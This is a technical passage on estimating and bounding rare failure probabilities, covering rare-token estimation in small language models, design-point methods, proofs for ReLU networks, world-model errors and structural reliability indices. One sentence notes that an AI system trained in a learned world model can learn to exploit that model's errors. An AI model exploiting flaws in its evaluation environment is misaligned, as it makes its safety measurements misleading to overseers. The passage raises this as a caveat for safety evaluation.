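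### Uncorrelated is not independent

A small example shows how recombining can go wrong. Suppose a whitened activation has two components and always lies on a circle of radius √2. The components are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their sum never exceeds 2. If one draws each component independently from its own distribution, the sum exceeds 2 about 10% of the time, because both can now be large at once.

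QLD can also underestimate the probability when certain prompts make all the components large together, because recombining the components breaks up these coincidences. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, find that QLD mostly overestimates, especially for the rarest tokens. They attribute this to the heavy tails and outliers of language-model activations, which can survive whitening.

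Parulekar and Liu also found an error in the part of the public QLD code that searches for the shortest vector. Wu and Hilton had mentioned minor bugs in the same part and expected them to have no effect, but Parulekar and Liu report that correcting the error improves QLD's results.

### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu propose an alternative that works like subset simulation, but on activations instead of inputs. It fits a distribution to 65,536 whitened activations and scores each sample point by the target's logit minus the largest other logit. Each stage keeps the highest-scoring 40% of its 2,000 sample points and starts random walks of 900 small steps from them. At 40% per stage, reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 stages.

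The fitted distribution still treats the 512 coordinates as independent, as Parulekar and Liu acknowledge. By default, they give each coordinate a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. In a check on twelve target tokens with hexadecimal prompts, a normal distribution gave estimates at least a thousand times too low for eleven tokens. The default Student-t distribution did so for one, and a version with still heavier tails did so for none. For two other kinds of prompt, the choice of distribution made little difference. The formula Φ(−β) also assumes normal tails, so using it in activation space is risky.

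They tested the method on the same models and prompt distributions, but without Wu and Hilton's fitted correction. In practice, nobody could fit that correction for rare tokens, because doing so requires the probabilities that the method is supposed to estimate. Their score stays finite when an estimate is zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. In the symmetric version, the penalty for an error by a factor of 1,000 is about 59 in either direction. In the asymmetric version, which closely follows Wu and Hilton's score, the penalty is about 6 for an overestimate and nearly 1,000 for an underestimate.

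| Penalty | Model | Token-gradient | Random-walk | QLD | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 1 layer | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| Symmetric | 2 layers | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| Symmetric | 4 layers | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| Asymmetric | 1 layer | 84,000 | 310,000 | 7.9 | 670 |
| Asymmetric | 2 layers | 340,000 | 290,000 | 2,000 | 20,500 |
| Asymmetric | 4 layers | 540,000 | 280,000 | 860 | 4,500 |

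Splitting does best under the symmetric penalty, though only narrowly with two layers, and QLD does best when underestimates are penalized more heavily. The importance sampling methods, which did best in the original comparison, come last in every row because they often find no suitable prompt and return zero. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the scoring, though the corrected QLD code may also have contributed to the change.

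Parulekar and Liu suggest that overestimates may be preferable in an audit for catastrophic risks. But QLD's overestimates are large. For seven of the eight prompt distributions in the one-layer model, its asymmetric losses match those from estimates that are all between about 120 and 1,300 times too high. QLD is also not a dependable upper limit, because some of its estimates on hexadecimal prompts must be far too low. For these target tokens, an overestimate can produce a loss of at most about 20, but QLD's average loss on those prompts is 14,600 with two layers and 6,700 with four.

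Splitting has less overall bias than QLD, but its errors vary more from token to token. The standard deviation of its errors, in powers of ten, ranges from 0.7 to 3.1 across the cases tested, compared with 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD. Repeated runs on the same token give similar results, so comparing them does not reveal these errors. Splitting also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD per token.

The reference values are uncertain too. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 2³² prompts, so the estimate of its probability has a relative standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the rarest tokens, splitting no longer beat QLD consistently under the symmetric penalty, but among tokens that appeared between 50 and 200 times, splitting still beat QLD in all three models.

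### Larger models and longer outputs

All these results come from models with at most four layers, and Parulekar and Liu say their method is untested at modern scale. Many larger language models compute logits from the final activations in the same way, so the target region would have the same geometry. But the activations may be distributed differently, and their distribution is the source of the errors in both QLD and splitting.

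Defining the failure as a single token is a more serious restriction. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer could block an unwanted token, and that the behaviours people worry about involve long stretches of text or actions in the outside world. When a model writes a sentence, it computes a new activation after every token, and each depends on the tokens before it, so no single convex region in the space of final activations describes the failure. Wu and Hilton suggest using a second model to define longer failures, for example by asking it whether a program contains bugs, but they don't test this.

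Some researchers estimate the probabilities of longer outputs without a design point in activation space. Parulekar and Liu describe 2026 work by Angell and colleagues that fixes a prompt and estimates how often a model's randomly sampled answers are harmful. The method uses importance sampling, altering the model's activations to make harmful answers more frequent, and needs far fewer samples than plain Monte Carlo. It doesn't need a fitted distribution of activations, because the randomness comes from the choice of each output token, and the model supplies each token's probability. Each estimate applies to a single prompt, so estimating how often a deployed model gives harmful answers would also require a distribution over prompts.

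## When does the result amount to a safety guarantee?

Most of the probabilities so far are estimates and may be too low. A guarantee requires an upper limit on the failure probability that holds whenever the stated assumptions do. To derive one from the design point, an analyst must prove that no failure lies within a distance β of the origin, and usually must also know something about the shape of the failure region.

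### What a proven distance implies

If the failure region is convex, the half-space beyond the tangent plane at u* contains all of it, so P ≤ Φ(−β). The activations for which a language model picks one particular token, described in the previous section, form a convex region.

If the safe region is convex, the inequality reverses. The safe region contains the ball of radius β and touches u*, so it must lie entirely on the near side of the tangent plane. Every point beyond the plane is therefore a failure, which gives P ≥ Φ(−β). This case is common, because any system that is safe only while several linear limits all hold has a convex safe region. One example is the noise-driven system that must stay below its limit for twenty steps. Its β is 4.39, so its failure probability is at least 5.6 × 10⁻⁶. The true value is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, so an engineer who reported the FORM value as an upper limit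 would understate the failure probability by a factor of about five.

Without any knowledge of the shape, β proves only that the ball of radius β is safe. Failure could fill all the space outside it, so the limit is the chance that n standard normal inputs lie further than β from the origin:

P ≤ Prob(χ²ₙ ≥ β²),

where χ²ₙ is a chi-square variable with n degrees of freedom.

| Inputs | Upper limit on P at β = 5 | β needed to prove P ≤ 10⁻⁶ |
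|---|---|---|
| Any number, convex failure region | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.75 |
| 2 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.26 |
| 10 | 0.0053 | 6.85 |
| 100 | nearly 1 | 13.5 |
| 1,000 | nearly 1 | 35.0 |

The limit is exact for a system that fails everywhere outside a ball. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) uses a five-input system of this kind as a test case because it has infinitely many dominating points. With a radius of 5, the system's failure probability is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, nearly 500 times the FORM value.

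Many real systems fall between these extremes. If a finite number of half-spaces, starting at distances β₁, …, βᵣ, together cover the failure region, then

P ≤ Φ(−β₁) + … + Φ(−βᵣ).

For the twenty-step system, this sum is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. The true value lies between the lower limit of 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ and this sum, and computing these bounds requires no random sampling. A complete set of dominating points provides such a cover by definition.

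### Proving that nothing is nearer

A guarantee based on these limits requires a proven lower bound on the distance β. A local search can't provide one, because finding a failure at distance d proves only that β is at most d.

Proof requires a search that rules out everything nearer. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, do this for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which turn an input x into y = max(x, 0). Once one knows which units are switched on, the whole network is a linear function. For each unit they introduce a variable z that is either 0 or 1, with the constraints

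y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ x − L(1 − z), y ≤ Uz,

where L and U are known lower and upper limits on x. If z is 1, these force y = x, and if z is 0, they force y = 0.

Finding the nearest failure is now a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver fixes some of the z, calculates a lower bound on the distance to any failure under that choice, and discards the choice if the bound exceeds the distance to a failure it has already found. When no choices remain, the solver has proved that the smallest distance it found is β, apart from rounding error. Forty units have about 10¹² on-off patterns, so the method is practical only if the solver can discard them in large groups.

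To find all the dominating points, Bai and colleagues repeat the search:

1. Find the nearest failure a₁.
2. Exclude the half-space behind it by adding the constraint a₁·(u − a₁) < 0.
3. Find the nearest remaining failure and exclude its half-space too.
4. Continue until the solver proves that no failures remain.

The last step matters most because it turns a list of failures into a complete cover. The method then samples from a mixture with equal weight around each point. For normal inputs and a piecewise-linear model, the number of draws needed for a given accuracy provably grows at most polynomially as the failure threshold rises. The method extends to inputs that follow a mixture of normal distributions, and to random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

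The largest toy network that Bai and colleagues tested has two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units each. A more realistic one, with ten inputs, two hidden layers and 20 neurons, classifies telescope images of particle showers as caused by gamma rays or cosmic rays. Bai and colleagues took one correctly classified image, added normal noise to its ten features, and estimated how often the classification would change. The failure region had 217 dominating points for the network and 53 for a random forest trained for the same task. With 50,000 draws, the confidence intervals were tight at every noise level. Tight intervals alone prove little, as the example of the tank that bursts or buckles showed, but here the dominating points cover the whole failure region, which rules out a missed region with enormous weights.

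A complete cover also makes a formal limit possible. If the nearest of r points lies at distance β, no failure in the sample can have a weight above r·exp(−β²/2). Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities can stray from its mean, then gives a confidence limit that doesn't rely on the sample variance. Suppose the nearest of 217 points were at distance 5:

| Proven facts, with ten inputs and β = 5 | Upper limit on P |
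|---|---|
| No failure is nearer than 5 | 5.3 × 10⁻³ |
| In addition, 217 half-spaces cover all failures | 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| In addition, 50,000 draws from the mixture | the estimate plus 4.4 × 10⁻⁶, with 95% confidence |
| The failure region is convex | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

More inputs soon make complete coverage impractical. The network for handwritten digits whose first 100 dominating points took a week to find has only 20 neurons in each of its two layers, but it has 784 inputs. An unfinished search still proves something. Because the points appear in order of distance, every failure not yet covered is at least as far away as the last point aₖ, so

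P ≤ Φ(−‖a₁‖) + … + Φ(−‖aₖ‖) + Prob(χ²ₙ ≥ ‖aₖ‖²).

With 784 inputs, though, the last term stays close to 1 until aₖ is about 28 units from the origin.

### A limit that survives many inputs

Measuring from random points instead of the origin avoids this problem. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality from the previous section then gives P ≤ Φ(−m) in any number of dimensions, where m is the median distance from a random point to the failure region. Ford and colleagues could only estimate m, but an exhaustive search can prove a lower bound on it.

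Suppose a solver checks five random points in standard normal space, and a point passes if no failure lies within distance 5 of it. If the median distance from a random point to the nearest failure were below 5, all five would pass with probability at most 1 in 32. So if all five pass, the failure probability P is at most Φ(−5) = 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ with about 97% confidence. This bound holds for any number of inputs, and it doesn't require the failure region to be convex or a count of its dominating points.

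The test is somewhat stricter than a search from the origin. With a flat boundary, each random point is about one unit nearer to the boundary or further from it than the origin is, so β typically has to be about 6.2 for all five to pass. On the digit network, the solver took an average of 1.7 hours per dominating point, so five searches would take about 8.5 hours at that rate, and proving that a ball contains no failure can be easier than finding the nearest one. But the test still needs an exhaustive search of the network, which nobody can run on a large world model with an AI system inside it.

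### Is it too strict to demand every point?

Bai and colleagues argued in 2021 that the standard criteria are too strict. In one of their tests, a random walk of ten steps fails if it ever rises above a limit, so it has ten dominating points. In the rarest case, the estimate was (9.15 ± 0.52) × 10⁻⁸ using only the nearest point and (9.23 ± 1.12) × 10⁻⁸ using all ten. Adding the other nine points changed the estimate by less than 1% and more than doubled the width of the interval.

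They checked their first explanation for this success and found it wrong. They had expected draws around the nearest point to produce practically no failures outside that point's half-space. At the highest noise level, 1.3% of the draws were such failures, so a sample of 10,000 was almost certain to contain some. These failures were harmless because nearly all had moderate weights. The dangerous failures are those closer than 2β to the mirror image of the nearest point, and the chance of drawing even one of them was below 1%.

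An engineer can use this result to make an estimate, but it doesn't help much with a guarantee. Its proof requires the nearest point and takes the limit as failure becomes ever rarer, while a guarantee concerns one system at one noise level. Bai and colleagues call the older criteria "safer" where finding every point is feasible, and offer theirs as a complement for problems where it isn't.

### Bounding a black box

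A mixed-integer program needs the equations of the whole system, which a simulator rarely provides in a usable form. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore replaces the unknown failure region with a larger one that can be searched exhaustively. The probability of the larger region is an upper bound on P.

They assume orthogonal monotonicity to ensure that the new region is larger. If an input vector causes failure, so does every vector that is at least as extreme in each component. One safe run then proves that every point in the box between the origin and that run is safe. Suppose that failures occur only where two standard normal inputs are both positive, and that runs at (4, 2) and (2, 4) were safe. Everything outside the two boxes might fail, so P is at most 5.5 × 10⁻⁴. A third safe run at (3, 3) reduces this upper limit to 9.0 × 10⁻⁵.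 A failed run proves that every more extreme point also fails, which gives a lower limit on P.

The method has four steps:

1. Run the simulator on inputs from any sampling method that produces both safe and failed runs near the boundary.
2. Train a small ReLU network to separate the two.
3. Make the network stricter until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the proven boxes. A mixed-integer program checks this.
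4. Find all the dominating points of the network's failure region, and estimate the region's probability by sampling from the mixture around them.

Using the boxes directly, without the network, would add many unnecessary corners because their outline is jagged. In a two-dimensional example, the boxes gave 64 dominating points and the network gave two, the correct number. The final step runs only the network, not the simulator. A poorly trained network makes the limit looser but not wrong. The result is still a random estimate, so the formal claim is that the probability of it falling below P by more than a chosen percentage is no greater than a chosen small value.

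In the two-dimensional example, where the failure probability is as low as 4 × 10⁻²⁴, the true value lay between the upper and lower limits in every case. The first-stage samples came from a cross-entropy method with a single normal density. That method's own estimates were about 50% too low, with a reported error below 5% in most cases. Adaptive multilevel splitting, a close relative of subset simulation, gave estimates that were 30 to 40% too low.

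The larger test has 15 random inputs. A human driver changes the acceleration of a leading car every four seconds for a minute, and an automated car follows it using a standard formula for keeping its distance. The network's region had 42 dominating points, compared with 5,644 for the boxes. Arief and colleagues calculate that checking whether the crash probability is below 10⁻⁸ would take 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds, while plain Monte Carlo would take 3.7 months. Plain Monte Carlo produced no crashes in their experiments, so there is no independent value to compare the limits with.

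The guarantee depends on monotonicity, and the evidence for monotonicity in the driving test is a set of plots. Each plot varies two of the first five inputs, holds the rest fixed, and shows crashes on one side of a boundary. But an early hard brake might slow both cars enough to prevent a crash that a later brake would have caused, and the plots may not show such an interaction. Arief and colleagues describe the task as close to monotone, which is not enough for the proof, and concede that the method gives no guarantee for other tasks. They suggest training a transformation to coordinates in which the failure region is monotone, though someone would then have to prove that it works.

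Boxes also become less informative as inputs are added. In the worst case, described by the theorem on how loose the limit can be, the uncertain layer along the boundary is roughly N^(−1/n) thick for N first-stage runs and n inputs. Halving the thickness takes four times as many runs with two inputs, but about 33,000 times as many with fifteen. The method may do better in practice.

### When the world model is wrong

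Every bound so far applies only to the simulated world. If P is the failure probability in the simulation and δ is the probability that the world model is wrong in a way that matters for safety, the real failure probability can be as high as P + δ. Suppose an engineer has proved that P ≤ 10⁻⁷ but thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the model omits a dangerous mechanism. The overall bound is then about 10⁻³, and proving a smaller P would barely lower it.

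A search for the nearest failure is especially vulnerable to model errors because it looks for whatever makes g fall fastest. Suppose the nearest real failure is at distance 5, but the model also predicts an impossible one at distance 4. The search returns the false failure, and the FORM estimate rises by a factor of 110. An engineer can catch this mistake by examining the design point. If the model instead omits a real failure at distance 4, the search returns the one at distance 5, and the result gives no sign of the omission. The video model described earlier, which made the other car vanish before a collision, had this kind of gap.

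If someone can prove that the model's g is never wrong by more than ε, counting every run with g ≤ ε as a failure allows for the error. In the linear system, which fails at a displacement of 10, allowing for an error of up to 0.5, or 5%, lowers β from 4.39 to 4.17 and nearly triples the failure probability, from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Such a bound is hard to prove for a learned model because the training data contain few examples near failure.

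Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Where World Models Break*, searched directly for errors of this kind. They looked for ordinary starting conditions and action sequences, permitted by the environment, on which a learned world model predicts badly. Their method, which needs no gradients, fits a statistical model to the errors found so far and uses it to propose new inputs. It also takes the worst inputs and changes one setting at a time to another permitted value.

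On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, each search could test 64 of 12,016 permitted inputs. The paper's method found an error above a fixed threshold in 55% of searches, compared with 41% for a standard search using a similar statistical model and 11% for random choice. The difference between the paper's method and the standard search could be due to chance. The random-choice result implies that only about 0.2% of the inputs produce errors above the threshold, so an average over all the inputs would hardly reveal them.

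The errors remained large with new random seeds and also affected neighbouring inputs, so they weren't flukes of single runs. The average error score was 1.25 around the worst inputs and at most 0.61 around the comparison inputs. In a second environment, one input raised the average error in a predicted position from 13 to 89 pixels. The readout that converts the model's features into positions contributed less than two pixels, so the error came almost entirely from the prediction itself.

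Shi and colleagues stress that a permitted input need not be common, and they do not estimate how often such errors would occur in use, which is the frequency δ requires. Their results do show that a model with good average accuracy can have whole regions of bad predictions. A design-point search may enter these regions or miss what lies behind them.

### The distribution in the tail

Even with a perfect simulator, the estimated failure probability depends on the distribution assumed for the inputs, and at β = 5 it depends on the tail, where there is almost no data. Take a single input that causes failure when it exceeds its mean by five standard deviations. If the input is normal, the failure probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. If it follows a Student-t distribution with ten degrees of freedom and the same variance, the probability is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, about 400 times higher. Yet the two distributions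 have nearly the same probability within two standard deviations of the mean, 95.4% for the normal and 95.1% for the Student-t.

An analyst who knows the Student-t distribution can transform it to standard normal space and get a correct β of 3.68, but the transformation can't be used to find out which distribution is right. Engineers have long records of wind speeds and steel strengths, and some theory about extremes, but much less to go on for the behaviour of pedestrians or of people trying to misuse an AI system. A deliberate attacker doesn't draw from a fixed distribution, so the probability derived from the proven distance isn't useful in that case, though the distance itself may be.

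### How engineers use the number

Structural engineers have coped with these problems for decades, mostly by using β to compare designs. The Eurocode, the common European standard for structural design, recommends a minimum β of 3.8 over fifty years for ordinary houses and offices, which corresponds to a failure probability of 7.2 × 10⁻⁵. The one-year minimum for these buildings is 4.7. The fifty-year minimum is 3.3 for farm buildings that people seldom enter and 4.3 for grandstands and concert halls.

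According to the standard, β does not necessarily indicate how often structures really fail. The calculation leaves out human error, which causes many failures. The targets are still useful because code writers calculated β for types of structure that had proved acceptable in use, with agreed distributions for loads and materials, and chose targets near those values. If the agreed distribution for wind is somewhat wrong, it distorts β for old and new designs in much the same way.

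A β of 3.8 for an AI system in a learned world model would have no such history, so the structural target doesn't simply carry over. Comparing two versions of an AI system in one world model makes more sense, since some of the model's errors affect both. The comparison is unreliable if one version was trained in that world model, because training can teach it to exploit the model's errors.

Engineers also check the design point itself, most simply by replaying it in a more accurate simulator. If the failure disappears, the engineer has found an error in the less accurate model. If it remains, the point's distance from the origin is an upper limit on β in the more accurate simulator. A replay can't reveal failures that are missing from the less accurate model.

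A stronger check is to use the world model only to choose the proposal density, then run the better simulator on the draws. The weights depend only on the input distribution and the proposal, so the estimate of the better simulator's failure probability is unbiased even if the world model is poor. With a flat boundary at β = 4, this takes about 450 runs of the better simulator. The draws can still miss a failure region that the world model lacks.

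### How bad are the failures?

A limit on the failure probability does not distinguish between a scratched bumper and a fatal crash if both make g negative. Broccardo and Royset, whose formula for the average depth of failure appeared at the start, add two measures that describe what lies beyond the design point.

The Mean Failure Point is the average of u over all failures. For a flat boundary, it lies in the same direction as the design point, at the distance given by that formula (3.28 for β = 3). If there is only one kind of failure, it describes a typical failure better than the design point does. For the tank that bursts at 3.5 and buckles at −3, however, the average is −2.25, where the tank is safe. When there are several kinds of failure, an engineer has to average each kind separately.

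The Buffered Reliability Index also accounts for the size of g. It builds on the buffered failure probability, which Rockafellar and Royset introduced in 2010. This probability is the largest share of all possible outcomes, counted from the worst, for which the average of g is no higher than zero. It includes all the failures and enough near-misses to balance them, so it is never smaller than P, and deeper failures make it larger. Applying −Φ⁻¹ turns it into an index on the same scale as β.

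Two beams both fail when a standard normal load u exceeds 3. The ductile beam has g = 3 − u for every load. The brittle beam has the same g up to u = 3, but above that its g falls ten times as fast.

| | Ductile beam | Brittle beam |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability index β | 3 | 3 |
| Failure probability | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 1.35 × 10⁻³ |
| Mean Failure Point | 3.28 | 3.28 |
| Average g when the beam fails | −0.28 | −2.8 |
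| Buffered failure probability | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻² |
| Buffered Reliability Index | 2.69 | 2.32 |

Only the measures that use the values of g beyond the boundary distinguish the beams. The Mean Failure Point does not, because it depends on the inputs that cause failure and not on the consequences of failure.

An engineer can compute the Mean Failure Point and the buffered failure probability from the draws around the design point, without further runs. The Mean Failure Point is the weighted average of the failing draws. The buffered failure probability is the smallest value, over all a ≥ 0, of the weighted average of max(0, 1 − a·g). This average also uses the draws that came close to failing.

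The buffered index changes if someone rewrites g, for example by cubing it. Hasofer and Lind removed this dependence from β, but the buffered index cannot avoid it because severity has to be measured in some unit. A specification used with this index needs a margin that still measures severity after failure. The distance between a car and a pedestrian guides the search well but is zero in every collision, whereas impact speed would distinguish mild collisions from severe ones.
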